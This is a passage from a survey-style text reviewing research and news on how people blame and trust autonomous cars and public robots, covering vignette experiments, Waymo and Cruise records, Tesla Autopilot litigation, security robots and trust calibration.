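There is some evidence that people demand more safety from machines. Mei and colleagues' participants wanted an AI driver to be safer than about 72% of human drivers before they would travel with it. For air traffic control, the figure was 75%. They wanted above-average safety from machines they considered less capable than humans, which is a modest double standard. Their answers were about willingness to travel, not blame, but they make it plausible that people generally hold machines to a higher standard and make allowances when an accident calls for a skill they associate with humans.

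*Road rage against the machine* (2025) provides more evidence of a bias against machines. The researchers gave crash stories from two previous studies in the United States and China to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-4 rated machine drivers more blameworthy than human drivers for identical harm, as people had, while GPT-3.5 showed no consistent bias. In a new crash story that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, the models and people alike judged the machine more harshly.

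The new human data support the result from the five ordinary emergencies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but they cover only one more crash, so they can't show whether the bias would reverse if a human driver had more warning. GPT-4's similar judgements add little evidence, because the model was trained on text that people wrote and could have picked up their bias. The researchers also suggest that the bias may have different causes in people and in models.

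They leave open whether the bias might be justified. One possible reason to treat a machine more strictly is that the software that failed in one car may be running in thousands of others. That is a good reason to worry more about the failure, but it doesn't make the driver of that car more to blame.

### Acting and doing nothing

The drivers in these stories were trying to avoid harm. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used a story in which somebody dies whatever the agent decides. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can do nothing, or divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill a miner working there. In one experiment, the agent could instead stop the train by dropping a heavy cart onto the track. Participants rated the blame on a scale from none to the most possible.

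| Decision | Repairman | Mechanical-looking robot |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: intervened | 47.9 | 24.0 |
| First experiment: did nothing | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Third experiment: intervened | 49.9 | 33.6 |
| Third experiment: did nothing | 32.2 | 38.7 |

Participants blamed the man much more than the robot for intervening, but blamed the robot slightly more for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot makes people think of a rational decision-maker that feels no guilt and should save the larger number of people. This is a belief about how a machine should choose, whereas the stereotypes Zhang and colleagues describe are about what it can do. In both cases, people seem to compare the machine with their idea of a typical machine, and the person with their idea of a typical person.

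The evidence for this pattern is weak. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce it, and in the third the difference between man and robot was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). When the pictures showed a humanoid robot, participants blamed it in much the same way as the man. But in the first experiment the difference between the two robots was not significant (*p* = 0.11), so the effect of appearance is uncertain.

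Malle and Scheutz's participants also explained their ratings, which revealed a problem with comparing averages. Depending on the experiment, 23% to 36% rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent, and many of them gave a rating of zero. A robot can therefore get a low average even if some people blame it quite heavily, because others think the question makes no sense and answer zero. Such zeros could lower the machine's score in any study that asks only for a number.

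People don't always want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, who judged a robot's choice between rescuing one innocent victim of an accident and rescuing two people who were to blame for it. They thought better of the robot when it rescued the innocent victim.

### When everyone knows the risk

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used another version of the story about Jarvis and the polluting fertiliser. They told 513 Americans that Jarvis was an employee of the farming company, a separate company working for it, or a robot with AI. Jarvis either knew or did not know that the fertiliser polluted the groundwater. In half the stories, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people became ill. In the other half, heavy rain diluted the pollution and nobody became ill.

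Participants thought the action equally wrong whether an employee, a company or a robot took it. Blame depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, which accounted for about 22% of the relevant variation, compared with 4% for the kind of agent. Participants blamed the employee and the company almost equally, and the robot somewhat less.

This result fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation quite well, even though it seems to contradict the road studies. The fertiliser story does not depend on fast reactions, and participants learned from it what Jarvis knew, so they did not have to guess what it could foresee. Without those two differences between people and machines, participants had less reason to blame one more than the other.

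Harm had opposite effects in the two studies, which is harder to explain. On the road, people blamed the machine more than the human only if there was a crash. On the farm, the robot was blamed less than the human by the widest margin when people became ill, and it was even blamed less than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when someone has been harmed, people hold back from blaming a robot because they don't want the humans responsible to escape blame. The farming story includes a company that runs the fields and could be blamed, while the stories about the deer and the child have no obvious owner or manufacturer.

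That explanation is reasonable, but the drop in the robot's blame may not be reliable. It was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). In the same researchers' experiment with three versions of a robot called Jarvis, harm had no significant overall effect on blame.

### When a person and a machine share control

Many people may be reluctant to blame a machine when they can blame a person instead. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described car crashes that each killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Each driver could be a person or a machine.

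In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's blame by 64 points out of 100, and whether that driver was human made no reliable difference. In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, because the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in. Participants then blamed the human driver more than the machine.

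The table shows how participants rated the machine for these double failures in the second study. The ratings combine answers about blame with answers about causing the death.

| Who was driving | Rating of the machine (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a person as backup | 59.5 |
| Person, with a machine as backup | 48.5 |

A machine can therefore get more blame than a human driver when each drives alone, and less when they share a car. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this because nobody shared control with their autonomous system. But their explanation doesn't account for the last row. A backup system exists to react in an emergency, which is supposedly what people think machines do best, yet it received the lowest rating. Awad and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest that people prefer to explain events by someone's voluntary choice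 rather than by a physical cause, and may see a machine as closer to a physical cause.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The person's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first two studies, 11 points higher when participants read a mock newspaper article, and 2.6 points higher in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The larger sample gives good evidence that the difference exists, and the difference went in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups. But a gap of 2.6 points might have little influence on how the public judges a real crash.

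Blaming the machine may also be a way of blaming its maker. In one of these studies, some participants rated how much they blamed the car and others how much they blamed its manufacturer, and the ratings were similar. If people often blame the car when they mean the company, some of the apparent bias against machines may be a demand that manufacturers do better.

### Driving and air traffic control

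To see whether these patterns extend beyond cars, Mei and colleagues asked a representative sample of 988 people in the UK about both driving and air traffic control. Each participant read about one arrangement between a human and an AI. The arrangements included a human operator using AI as a tool to analyse information, an AI trainee working under human supervision, and an AI manager in full control. Participants rated their trust in the human and the AI, and how much they would blame each for a failure.

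On average, participants blamed the AI more than the human, by 0.7 points out of ten for driving and 0.5 for air traffic control. They blamed the human more only when the AI was a trainee. The result was the same in both fields, even though participants thought that air traffic control required more expertise and that its failures could do more harm.

These averages do not compare people and machines for identical accidents. A fully automated manager leaves no human in control, so it makes sense to blame it more. The results for AI as a tool are more informative, because participants blamed the AI more even though a person made the decisions. This seems to conflict with Awad and colleagues' finding that the person gets more blame when both the person and the machine make mistakes.

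The way the mistakes were connected could explain the difference. In the failure that Mei and colleagues described for the AI tool, the human misjudged the situation because the AI had miscalculated. In the failure involving the trainee, the human supervisor failed to correct the AI's mistake, as did the human backup driver in Awad and colleagues' stories. People may excuse someone a machine has misled but not someone who was supposed to be watching it. Mei and colleagues did not test this directly, because each arrangement had a different kind of failure.

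Before any failure, participants trusted the human operators more than the AI, by 1.8 points for driving and 2.5 for air traffic control. Even after the humans failed, participants trusted them more than they had trusted the AI before it failed. Mei and colleagues write in their results that the humans lost more trust after failing, but in their discussion they write that the AI did. Their figures for the representative sample suggest that neither is generally true, because the gap in trust between human and AI narrowed by 0.2 points after the failure in air traffic control and widened by 0.2 in driving.

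### Responsible tools

People can hold an AI tool partly responsible even when it has not misled anyone. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver with an AI assistant that could only provide information, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active in some stories and inactive in others, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. The 746 participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a 200-point scale.

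| Outcome | Change in driver's rating when the AI was active | Change in AI's rating when it was active |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | −28 | +47 |
| No crash | −43 | +137 |

After a crash, participants still rated the driver 68 points higher than the active assistant. When there was no crash, they gave the two similar credit. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, so a human-sounding voice does not explain why it shared responsibility. Participants also agreed strongly that the assistant was a tool.

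Longin and colleagues then told 194 other people about a similar warning system without AI. They did not hold this system more responsible for a crash when it was active, which suggests that the AI label matters. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points when the system was active. This drop was not significant in the main statistical model, but the margin of error was about 12 points, so ordinary technology may also reduce drivers' blame somewhat.

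Participants could have meant only that this tool was causally responsible, but their separate ratings of praise and blame followed the same pattern, so they seem to have meant more than that. The researchers tested the system without AI only in crashes, so it is unclear whether people would also have given it a lot of credit for preventing one.

The AI may get a large share of the credit mainly because it acts as an adviser, rather than because it is an AI. Longin and colleagues point to research showing that human advisers also get more credit when things go well than blame when they go badly. A passenger who shouts a warning to the driver might be judged the same way.

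### Passengers in driverless cars

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) tested whether people blame a passenger who neither drives nor gives advice. Its seven experiments involved 2,668 people in China and South Korea. In the scenarios, the vehicle that hit and injured a pedestrian was an ordinary taxi carrying a passenger, a driverless taxi carrying a passenger, or a private driverless car carrying its owner. The driverless cars had no steering wheel or pedals, so their occupants could not have taken control.

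In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the person in the vehicle and another party, such as the taxi driver or the manufacturer. They gave the passenger in a driverless taxi 0.67 standard deviations more responsibility than the passenger in an ordinary taxi, and gave the private owner 1.07 standard deviations more than the ordinary passenger. The pattern held when participants rated the passenger separately instead of dividing points, and when they imagined being the passenger, although people usually judge themselves leniently.

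Owning the car can explain some of the owner's responsibility, but not that of a passenger in a driverless taxi. Zhai and colleagues first suspected that participants overestimated how much control such a passenger had, but participants in both countries rated all three people's control about equally. In the next experiment, participants agreed more strongly that the users of driverless cars should have expected such an accident, and this belief was associated with holding them more responsible.

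The belief statistically accounted for about 45% of the difference between the two taxi passengers and 40% of the difference between the owner and the ordinary passenger. Participants rated foreseeability only after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have used the rating to justify a judgement they had already made. The belief also concerns a less specific risk than the one Zhang and colleagues studied. A driver near a bus can foresee that someone may cross, whereas a passenger who gets into a driverless taxi can foresee only that such vehicles sometimes crash, which is also true of taxis with human drivers. Participants may have thought the driverless taxi was the riskier choice.

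In one experiment the car hit the pedestrian on its way to pick up the person who had ordered it. Participants still held the owner of a private driverless car more responsible than either taxi customer, but their ratings of the two taxi customers differed by only about 0.2 points out of ten. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on foreseeability, because someone who orders a driverless taxi has made the same choice, and could foresee the same risks, whether or not the taxi has arrived. Being in the car when it hits someone seems itself to increase the responsibility people assign to a passenger, even if the passenger can do nothing to stop it.

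## How do these judgements play out when robots work in public?

Like the pedestrians in the driverless-car crash stories, most people who meet a robot in public have no say in whether it operates there. They get neither the safety briefing given to a factory worker nor the manual given to a buyer. They may see the robot for ten seconds, seldom know who runs it, and almost never know how often it has been in a collision.

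Trust is usually defined as a willingness to depend on the robot, but this definition fits bystanders badly. Someone who crosses in front of a delivery robot depends on its brakes whether they are willing to or not. The only way to withhold trust is to keep clear of the robot, which is harder for a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement than for someone who can step into the road.

Moe and Andrews (2026) warn in *Make Room for Robots* that badly integrated robots could obstruct or injure pedestrians and cyclists and surveil citizens without their consent. They also expect benefits, such as help for housebound older people. They say the public wants to be consulted, to have clear rules for how robots behave, and to see safety data released. Bystanders can't get this data by looking at a robot, and most of it so far comes from driverless taxis.

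### Safety records and surveys

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its safety figures to the end of June 2026 cover 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. The reduction was 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Waymo's safety data page also covers serious injuries and crashes that set off an airbag. Dividing the number of crashes avoided by the percentage reduction gives the approximate totals in the last two columns.

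| Kind of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag set off | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |

The figure for injuries of any kind is based on many crashes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still very large. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American roads average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles.

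Waymo compiled these figures itself, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, that some of it involved the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Quartz also describes the human drivers as travelling identical routes, whereas Waymo refers more loosely to benchmarks for human crashes on surface streets. Analysts quoted by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record is therefore strong evidence about Waymo's cars in those cities but weak evidence about other driverless cars.

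Public opinion is much less favourable. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 41,932 people in 51 countries, published in 2020, in which 44.4% thought automated vehicles were somewhat or very safe. It also cites a 2023 survey by the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, in which about 70% of more than 2,000 British adults said they would not feel comfortable in a car travelling at 70 miles an hour with no human control.

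Comparing these percentages with Waymo's does not establish that the public undertrusts autonomous cars. The surveys are older than most of Waymo's driving, and they cover the whole technology, including cars that nobody has tested properly. A British driver who would refuse to be driven at 70 miles an hour is not disputing data from surface streets in Phoenix. Showing undertrust would require asking people how often they think a particular company's cars crash on particular roads.

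Passengers and pedestrians can't tell from their own experience whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's figures imply about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for its own cars. Over 1,000 miles, a rider would have a 99.6% chance of seeing no injury crash with human drivers and a 99.9% chance with Waymo, a difference too small to notice. The cat owners in the safari study could learn something from each check, but passengers and pedestrians have to decide whether to believe a published figure.

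Waymo counted more than 100,000 riders in its driverless cars in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas between February and August 2026. These riders had put their names on a list, so the counts are weak evidence of what a typical resident thinks, and a person can ride in a driverless car despite feeling uneasy about the technology. The counts do show that driverless cars can attract many riders even when their average survey rating is low.

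### One accident and its aftermath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which pulling over would have been sensible. Unlike the delivery robot in the suitcase example, Cruise's car had a sensor pointing the right way. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view until the car finally stopped, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them as part of a person. A witness who could see the cameras would probably have assumed that the car knew where she was.

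Cruise's first accounts to journalists left out the dragging. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

The accident's effect on confidence in the technology as a whole is much harder to find. AAA, the American motoring organisation, surveys drivers each January. In 2023, nine months before the accident, 68% said they were afraid of riding in a self-driving car. In 2024, three months after it, 66% did. The large rise, from 55% to 68%, came in the 2023 survey, before the Cruise accident. A national survey could easily miss a loss of confidence in San Francisco, but there is no sign in these results that the accident turned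 the country against driverless cars.

### After a cyberattack

People in an experiment made a similar distinction between one vehicle and the technology. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 163 people in the UK a simulated journey from inside a self-driving car called "Vehicle X". The participants first read a review that gave the car star ratings for ten features, then watched it deal with several buses until its dashboard malfunctioned and an alarm began to beep. The researchers told them that this was a cyberattack. About half then read four statements describing a good response by the company, and the rest read four describing a bad one.

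The table gives average trust out of 100. The last two columns combine the published averages for the groups that read each kind of response.

| Trust in | Before the journey | After the attack, good response | After the attack, bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle X | 80 | 44 | 25 |
| The company behind it | 70 | 48 | 18 |
| Self-driving cars in general | 37 | 47 | 35 |

The attack greatly reduced trust in the vehicle and the company. Average trust in self-driving cars in general was about 41 afterwards, slightly higher than at the start, though the researchers did not test this change and may have worded the question slightly differently each time. In the matched-accident experiments, people's attitudes to the technology predicted how much they trusted a particular autonomous car after an incident. The reverse effect, of one car's failure on trust in the whole technology, seems to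 be weaker.

The starting figure of 80 is also surprisingly high. The same people had just given self-driving cars in general 37 out of 100, and all they had learned since was a set of star ratings for a fictional car. They may have thought the question was about the ratings. Even so, trust that rises this easily can't have much basis.

One of the ten ratings covered cyber security, and the researchers varied it from 0.8 to 4.8 stars. It had no significant effect on trust in Vehicle X at any stage, although people who saw the lowest rating began with less trust in the company. Cyber security also came near the bottom when participants rated the features they wanted in such a car. They apparently ignored a warning about cyber security, which was about to fail.

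The company's response changed blame as well as trust. Participants who read about the bad response agreed more strongly that the company was most to blame for the attack itself, even though the response came after it. They may have inferred, with some reason, that a company that handles an attack badly was probably careless beforehand. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues ran further experiments in Japan and found largely the same pattern. Cruise's case also fits this pattern, since the company lost its permits partly because of what it told people after the accident.

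### May a driverless car break the rules?

Participants trusted Vehicle X less after it overtook a bus than after it waited behind one, although it obeyed the Highway Code throughout. Taking even a small visible risk seems to reduce people's trust in a car, but a car that takes no risks can be a nuisance or worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a Waymo car in Phoenix in 2023 that would not follow a police officer's instruction to take another route ahead of a parade. It stopped the traffic, and neither the officer nor the passengers knew what to do.

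Zhang and colleagues studied how people judge a car that uses discretion. In their first experiment, 129 people in the UK read nine stories in which a car straddled broken white lines, which British law allows if the driver judges it safe and necessary. In the second, 152 people read nearly the same stories with solid double lines, which the car was not allowed to cross. The reasons for crossing included a pedestrian walking into the road, water covering part of it, and a cyclist ahead. The driver was either an advanced autonomous system or a highly capable person.

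When the manoeuvre was illegal, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the person and trusted it less. When it was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that once an action is within the law, people judge how well the car did it rather than whether it should have done it. They had predicted harsher judgements of the machine because people think of computers as rule-followers. A computer that improvises therefore seems abnormal, and abnormal events make people think about how things might have gone otherwise.

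This gives manufacturers a reason to program cars that never cross a solid line, even to let an ambulance through. The patient would be delayed, but there would be no visible damage to a car. A third experiment examined cars that held back when they could have acted. Across the experiments, people's acceptance of self-driving cars could rise or fall with the outcome of the story. Outcomes are a poor test of a driving policy because good decisions can end badly and reckless ones often end well. Zhang and colleagues want formal protocols for when a car may use discretion, which would at least let an investigator judge the decision by the information available to the car.

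### Autopilot and other product names

Driver-assistance systems raise a different problem because the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. Tesla's published crash rates for Autopilot are well below the American average, but people use it mostly on fast main roads, where all cars crash less often per mile, and a human driver is there to correct its mistakes. The rates measure the car and driver together, so they don't measure how often the car would crash if the driver stopped paying attention.

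A system's name may encourage drivers to expect too much of it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, identified only by name. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other system. General Motors' Super Cruise, one of the others, did allow hands-free driving on certain motorways, so drivers expected too much of Autopilot and perhaps too little of Super Cruise. Some drivers had doubtless heard of Autopilot before, so news coverage may have influenced them as much as the name did.

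The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, reached a similar view when it closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and it wrote that the name could lead drivers to trust the system too much. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers, but NHTSA did not make it change the name.

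Since 2023 California law has barred manufacturers from naming or marketing a partially automated driving system in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. In a separate case under older advertising rules, a judge found that Tesla had misled customers by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted that finding in December 2025 and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and dropped the threat. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is broader and provides for criminal offences where marketing could confuse drivers about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

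Juries have been less consistent. In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in cases where the plaintiffs blamed Autopilot for crashes. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found against the company over a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran through a junction and hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it. Tesla argued that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

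The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The split resembles the results of the experiments on shared control, in which people blamed the human driver more than the machine when both had failed. But the jurors heard weeks of evidence about how Tesla had designed and advertised the system, and they were judging a company that could have foreseen McGee's mistake. Participants in the experiments read a paragraph about two drivers that didn't include such a company.

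### Security robots

In 2019 a woman in Huntington Park, California, saw a fight break out near a park and ran to a tall, egg-shaped robot marked "POLICE". She pressed its emergency button several times. The robot told her to step out of the way, then continued along its usual route, pausing to ask visitors to keep the park clean. The police later explained that calls from the button did not yet reach them and went instead to the manufacturer, Knightscope.

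Her mistake was reasonable, because an emergency button on a police robot ought to call the police, and a passer-by has no way of knowing that it doesn't. The experiments on appearance are mostly about eyes, arms and voices, but in public a label or a uniform colour can raise perceived capability just as effectively, because people assume that an institution backs the robot.

Enthusiasm for security and police robots has risen and fallen. Proof News, an investigative outlet, counted at least 21 security-robot systems across the United States in the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* that New York's police cancelled a contract for a robotic dog after a public backlash. Critics objected to surveillance and to how the police spent money.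 The dog had not malfunctioned, and better performance would not have resolved these objections.

Distrust of this kind is about how a robot uses its authority. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (Ye and Robert, 2026) studied it using two ideas from research on human officials. *Interactional fairness* concerns how an official treats people, including whether they get an explanation. *Distributive fairness* concerns whether outcomes fall evenly on different people. Both affected trust, which increased when a robot explained itself clearly and when it enforced rules consistently, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026).

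Explanations should be easier to provide in public than consistency, since a robot can give one in a few seconds to someone it will never meet again. Consistency is much harder for a bystander to see. Suppose a robot at an office entrance wrongly stops 20 permitted visitors a day. It can give each of them a polite reason, but only the operator's records would show whether it stops everyone at the same rate or more often stops people whom its camera recognises badly.

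A robot can treat all visitors the same way and still be inaccurate, for example by misreading every badge. Its explanation may also lead people to trust a decision more than they should. Trust in a security robot is only loosely connected with obedience to it. People may do what it says because they expect a human guard to arrive if they refuse.

### Robots on pavements and in hospitals

Passers-by often react to a delivery robot for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. The Star's *A woman was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (October 2026) reported that a woman in Pennsylvania stood in a pavement robot's way in protest until the police intervened. A questionnaire about the robot's reliability would not have predicted what she did. Online surveys can still be used to compare opinions of different robots. *To Smile or Not to Smile?*, by Schneider, Billah and Fitter,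 compared Dax, an expressive delivery robot, with the plainer and more common Starship in this way, but survey respondents don't have to get past either robot on a pavement.

Serena Booth's dormitory experiment at Harvard, with a robot called Gaia, is one of the clearest tests of how people behave when they don't know they are in a study. Robohub reports that individuals let the robot in in 19% of trials, while groups did so in 71%. When Gaia was inside and asked individuals to let it out, 40% agreed, which was not a statistically significant difference from 19%. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access to the building.

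The individual and group figures come from only 16 people and 14 groups, so the true rates could be quite different, but the gap between them is too large to dismiss. Most laboratory studies can't detect it because they test people one at a time. Being in a group may make a strange robot seem less threatening, or more of a joke. Either way, anyone who used trust measured in private to predict behaviour on a busy street would probably underestimate how often people go along with a robot. In the simulated evacuation that Wagner cites, though, a robot had little influence on a crowd.

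In hospitals, staff meet the same robot every day. In a 2008 paper on a delivery robot in an American hospital, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi found that staff on the maternity ward liked it, while those on wards with sicker patients and more interruptions resented it for getting in the way. The robot did the same job on each ward, and reactions differed because of the work going on around it, which a rating of the robot's competence would not capture.

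Patients are more like bystanders. Researchers have tested robots that take swab samples, and a patient who sits down in front of one has a few seconds to decide whether to hold still. Organisational researchers use the term *swift trust* for trust that people must form before they have any relevant experience, and they have studied it in teams that come together for a single job. But a patient may hold still because they trust the clinic rather than the robot, or just because they don't want to make a fuss.

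### The people behind the robot

Booth steered Gaia from out of sight, and whether people thought it was autonomous did not predict whether they helped it. Commercial robots can have hidden operators as well. In 2019 it emerged that Kiwibot, whose small robots delivered food around the Berkeley campus of the University of California, had workers in Colombia sending the robots directions every five to ten seconds. The robots had cartoon faces on their screens, and when one caught fire in 2018, students held a candlelit vigil for it.

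Driverless taxis also get help from remote staff. Waymo's staff answer questions when a car's software can't determine how to proceed, though the company says they don't drive the car remotely. In February 2026, its chief safety officer told a US Senate hearing that some of these staff work in the Philippines. Passengers could have read about remote assistance before then, but a pedestrian who sees an empty driver's seat has no reason to think that someone overseas might be helping the car.

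In the experiment with Pepper in a house, people behaved much the same whether or not they knew about its operator. Telling the public that a robot has an operator might therefore change little about how they treat robots on the street, but it could change whom they blame. The vignette studies found that people blame a machine more when they think it acts by itself, and they can't blame an operator they don't know about. If a remote worker steers a robot into someone's ankle, witnesses who don't know about the operator will blame the robot, and perhaps the company, but they won't ask how many robots the worker was watching or how delayed the video was.

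A hidden operator would also change the case of the boy behind the suitcase. If someone in another city were watching the delivery robot's camera feed at that moment, the boy might be right to think he had been seen, but he would have no way to tell from the pavement.

The same camera may be recording the boy on the pavement. Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?* warns that people easily overlook the privacy risks of robots they regard as pets, citing Roomba owners who describe the vacuum cleaner as a member of the family, though it maps their home. It argues that consumers should understand what data their robots collect. A Roomba's owner can at least read the privacy policy or turn the robot off, but the boy can do neither and may not know which company to ask.

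## Can people's expectations be matched to what a robot can do?

A company that runs delivery robots could print a warning on each one that it can't see over luggage, but this would help a child hidden behind a suitcase only if he had read the warning and remembered it before stepping out. The company could also make the robot show how confident it is, explain its decisions or signal what it has detected. It could let people watch the robot fail, or give it a body that doesn't suggest abilities it lacks. Researchers have tested versions of most of these remedies, but often by asking whether people trust the robot more afterwards, which doesn't show whether their expectations match what it can do.

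### Raising trust and calibrating it

Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a railway station and tells 100 passengers whether to turn left or right for their trains. It directs 70 of them correctly, but sends the other 30 the wrong way because it doesn't receive late platform changes. Passengers who ignore it turn the other way. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the robot | Follow it when it is right (of 70) | Follow it when it is wrong (of 30) | Reach their train (of 100) |
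|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| Friendly voice | 60 | 27 | 63 |
| Sign: "I can make mistakes" | 40 | 5 | 65 |
| Sign: "I don't know about late platform changes" | 52 | 3 | 79 |

The friendly voice raises the number of followers from 60 to 87, and would probably raise trust ratings too, but seven more people miss their trains. The general sign also leaves passengers worse off, because it makes them doubt good and bad directions alike. The specific sign works because passengers learn from it when to doubt the robot. The plain robot has 60 followers and the one with the specific sign has 55, so a researcher who counted only followers might conclude that the sign had achieved very little.

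Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, asked 326 people about a guide robot that had made a mistake. Their finding was similar to the one about the friendly voice. A simple apology made people like the robot more and intend to use it more, even though an apology doesn't improve a robot's ability to navigate.

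The columns separate right directions from wrong ones, a distinction researchers now draw quite often. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts adopting a wrong answer as over-reliance, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Yet many studies still count how often people follow a system, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

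*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests separately whether people with high trust accept more wrong advice and whether people with low trust reject more correct advice. The advice comes from an AI assistant, though, and few robot trials separate these two errors. Some of the best evidence on these remedies therefore comes from software rather than robots.

### Stating limits in advance

Telling people a machine's limits should correct the belief that a machine that usually works will always work. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such statements on 418 people in the UK, using software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Participants saw the software's predictions for 15 photographs, each with a reliability score. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators could earn a bonus.

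Before starting, one group of participants saw no detailed examples. Three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Good and bad examples had the same effect. The group that learned about this limitation differed from the group without examples on only some measures of calibration. It did not differ significantly from the group that saw both kinds of example, so learning about the limitation may not have been what helped.

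Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experienced mattered more than the introduction. The set of photographs participants saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust in the predictions was, compared with about 3% for the introduction. However, the set accounted for only 6% of the variation in trust itself. If most people rate their trust at around 70% whatever they see, they will look well calibrated when the software is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated when it isn't. Unsurprisingly, participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, since they never learned the true diagnoses.

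Information about a robot's limits may be easier to use when it concerns a particular task. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and showed them real results from robot arms doing 16 household tasks, such as stacking cups. Before watching a video of each attempt, participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures. They trusted the robot more when its stated success rate was higher, as calibration requires. They also valued the descriptions of failures, which developers often leave out of their published results.

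People need information about the specific task to judge what a robot can do. In one example, the robot's estimated success rate for moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door was 20%, although it had succeeded 80% of the time at a similar task. Someone who knew only the 80% figure would expect far too much. The study measured what people said about the robot, so it can't show how they would have acted around it, such as whether they would have stood ready to catch the bottle.

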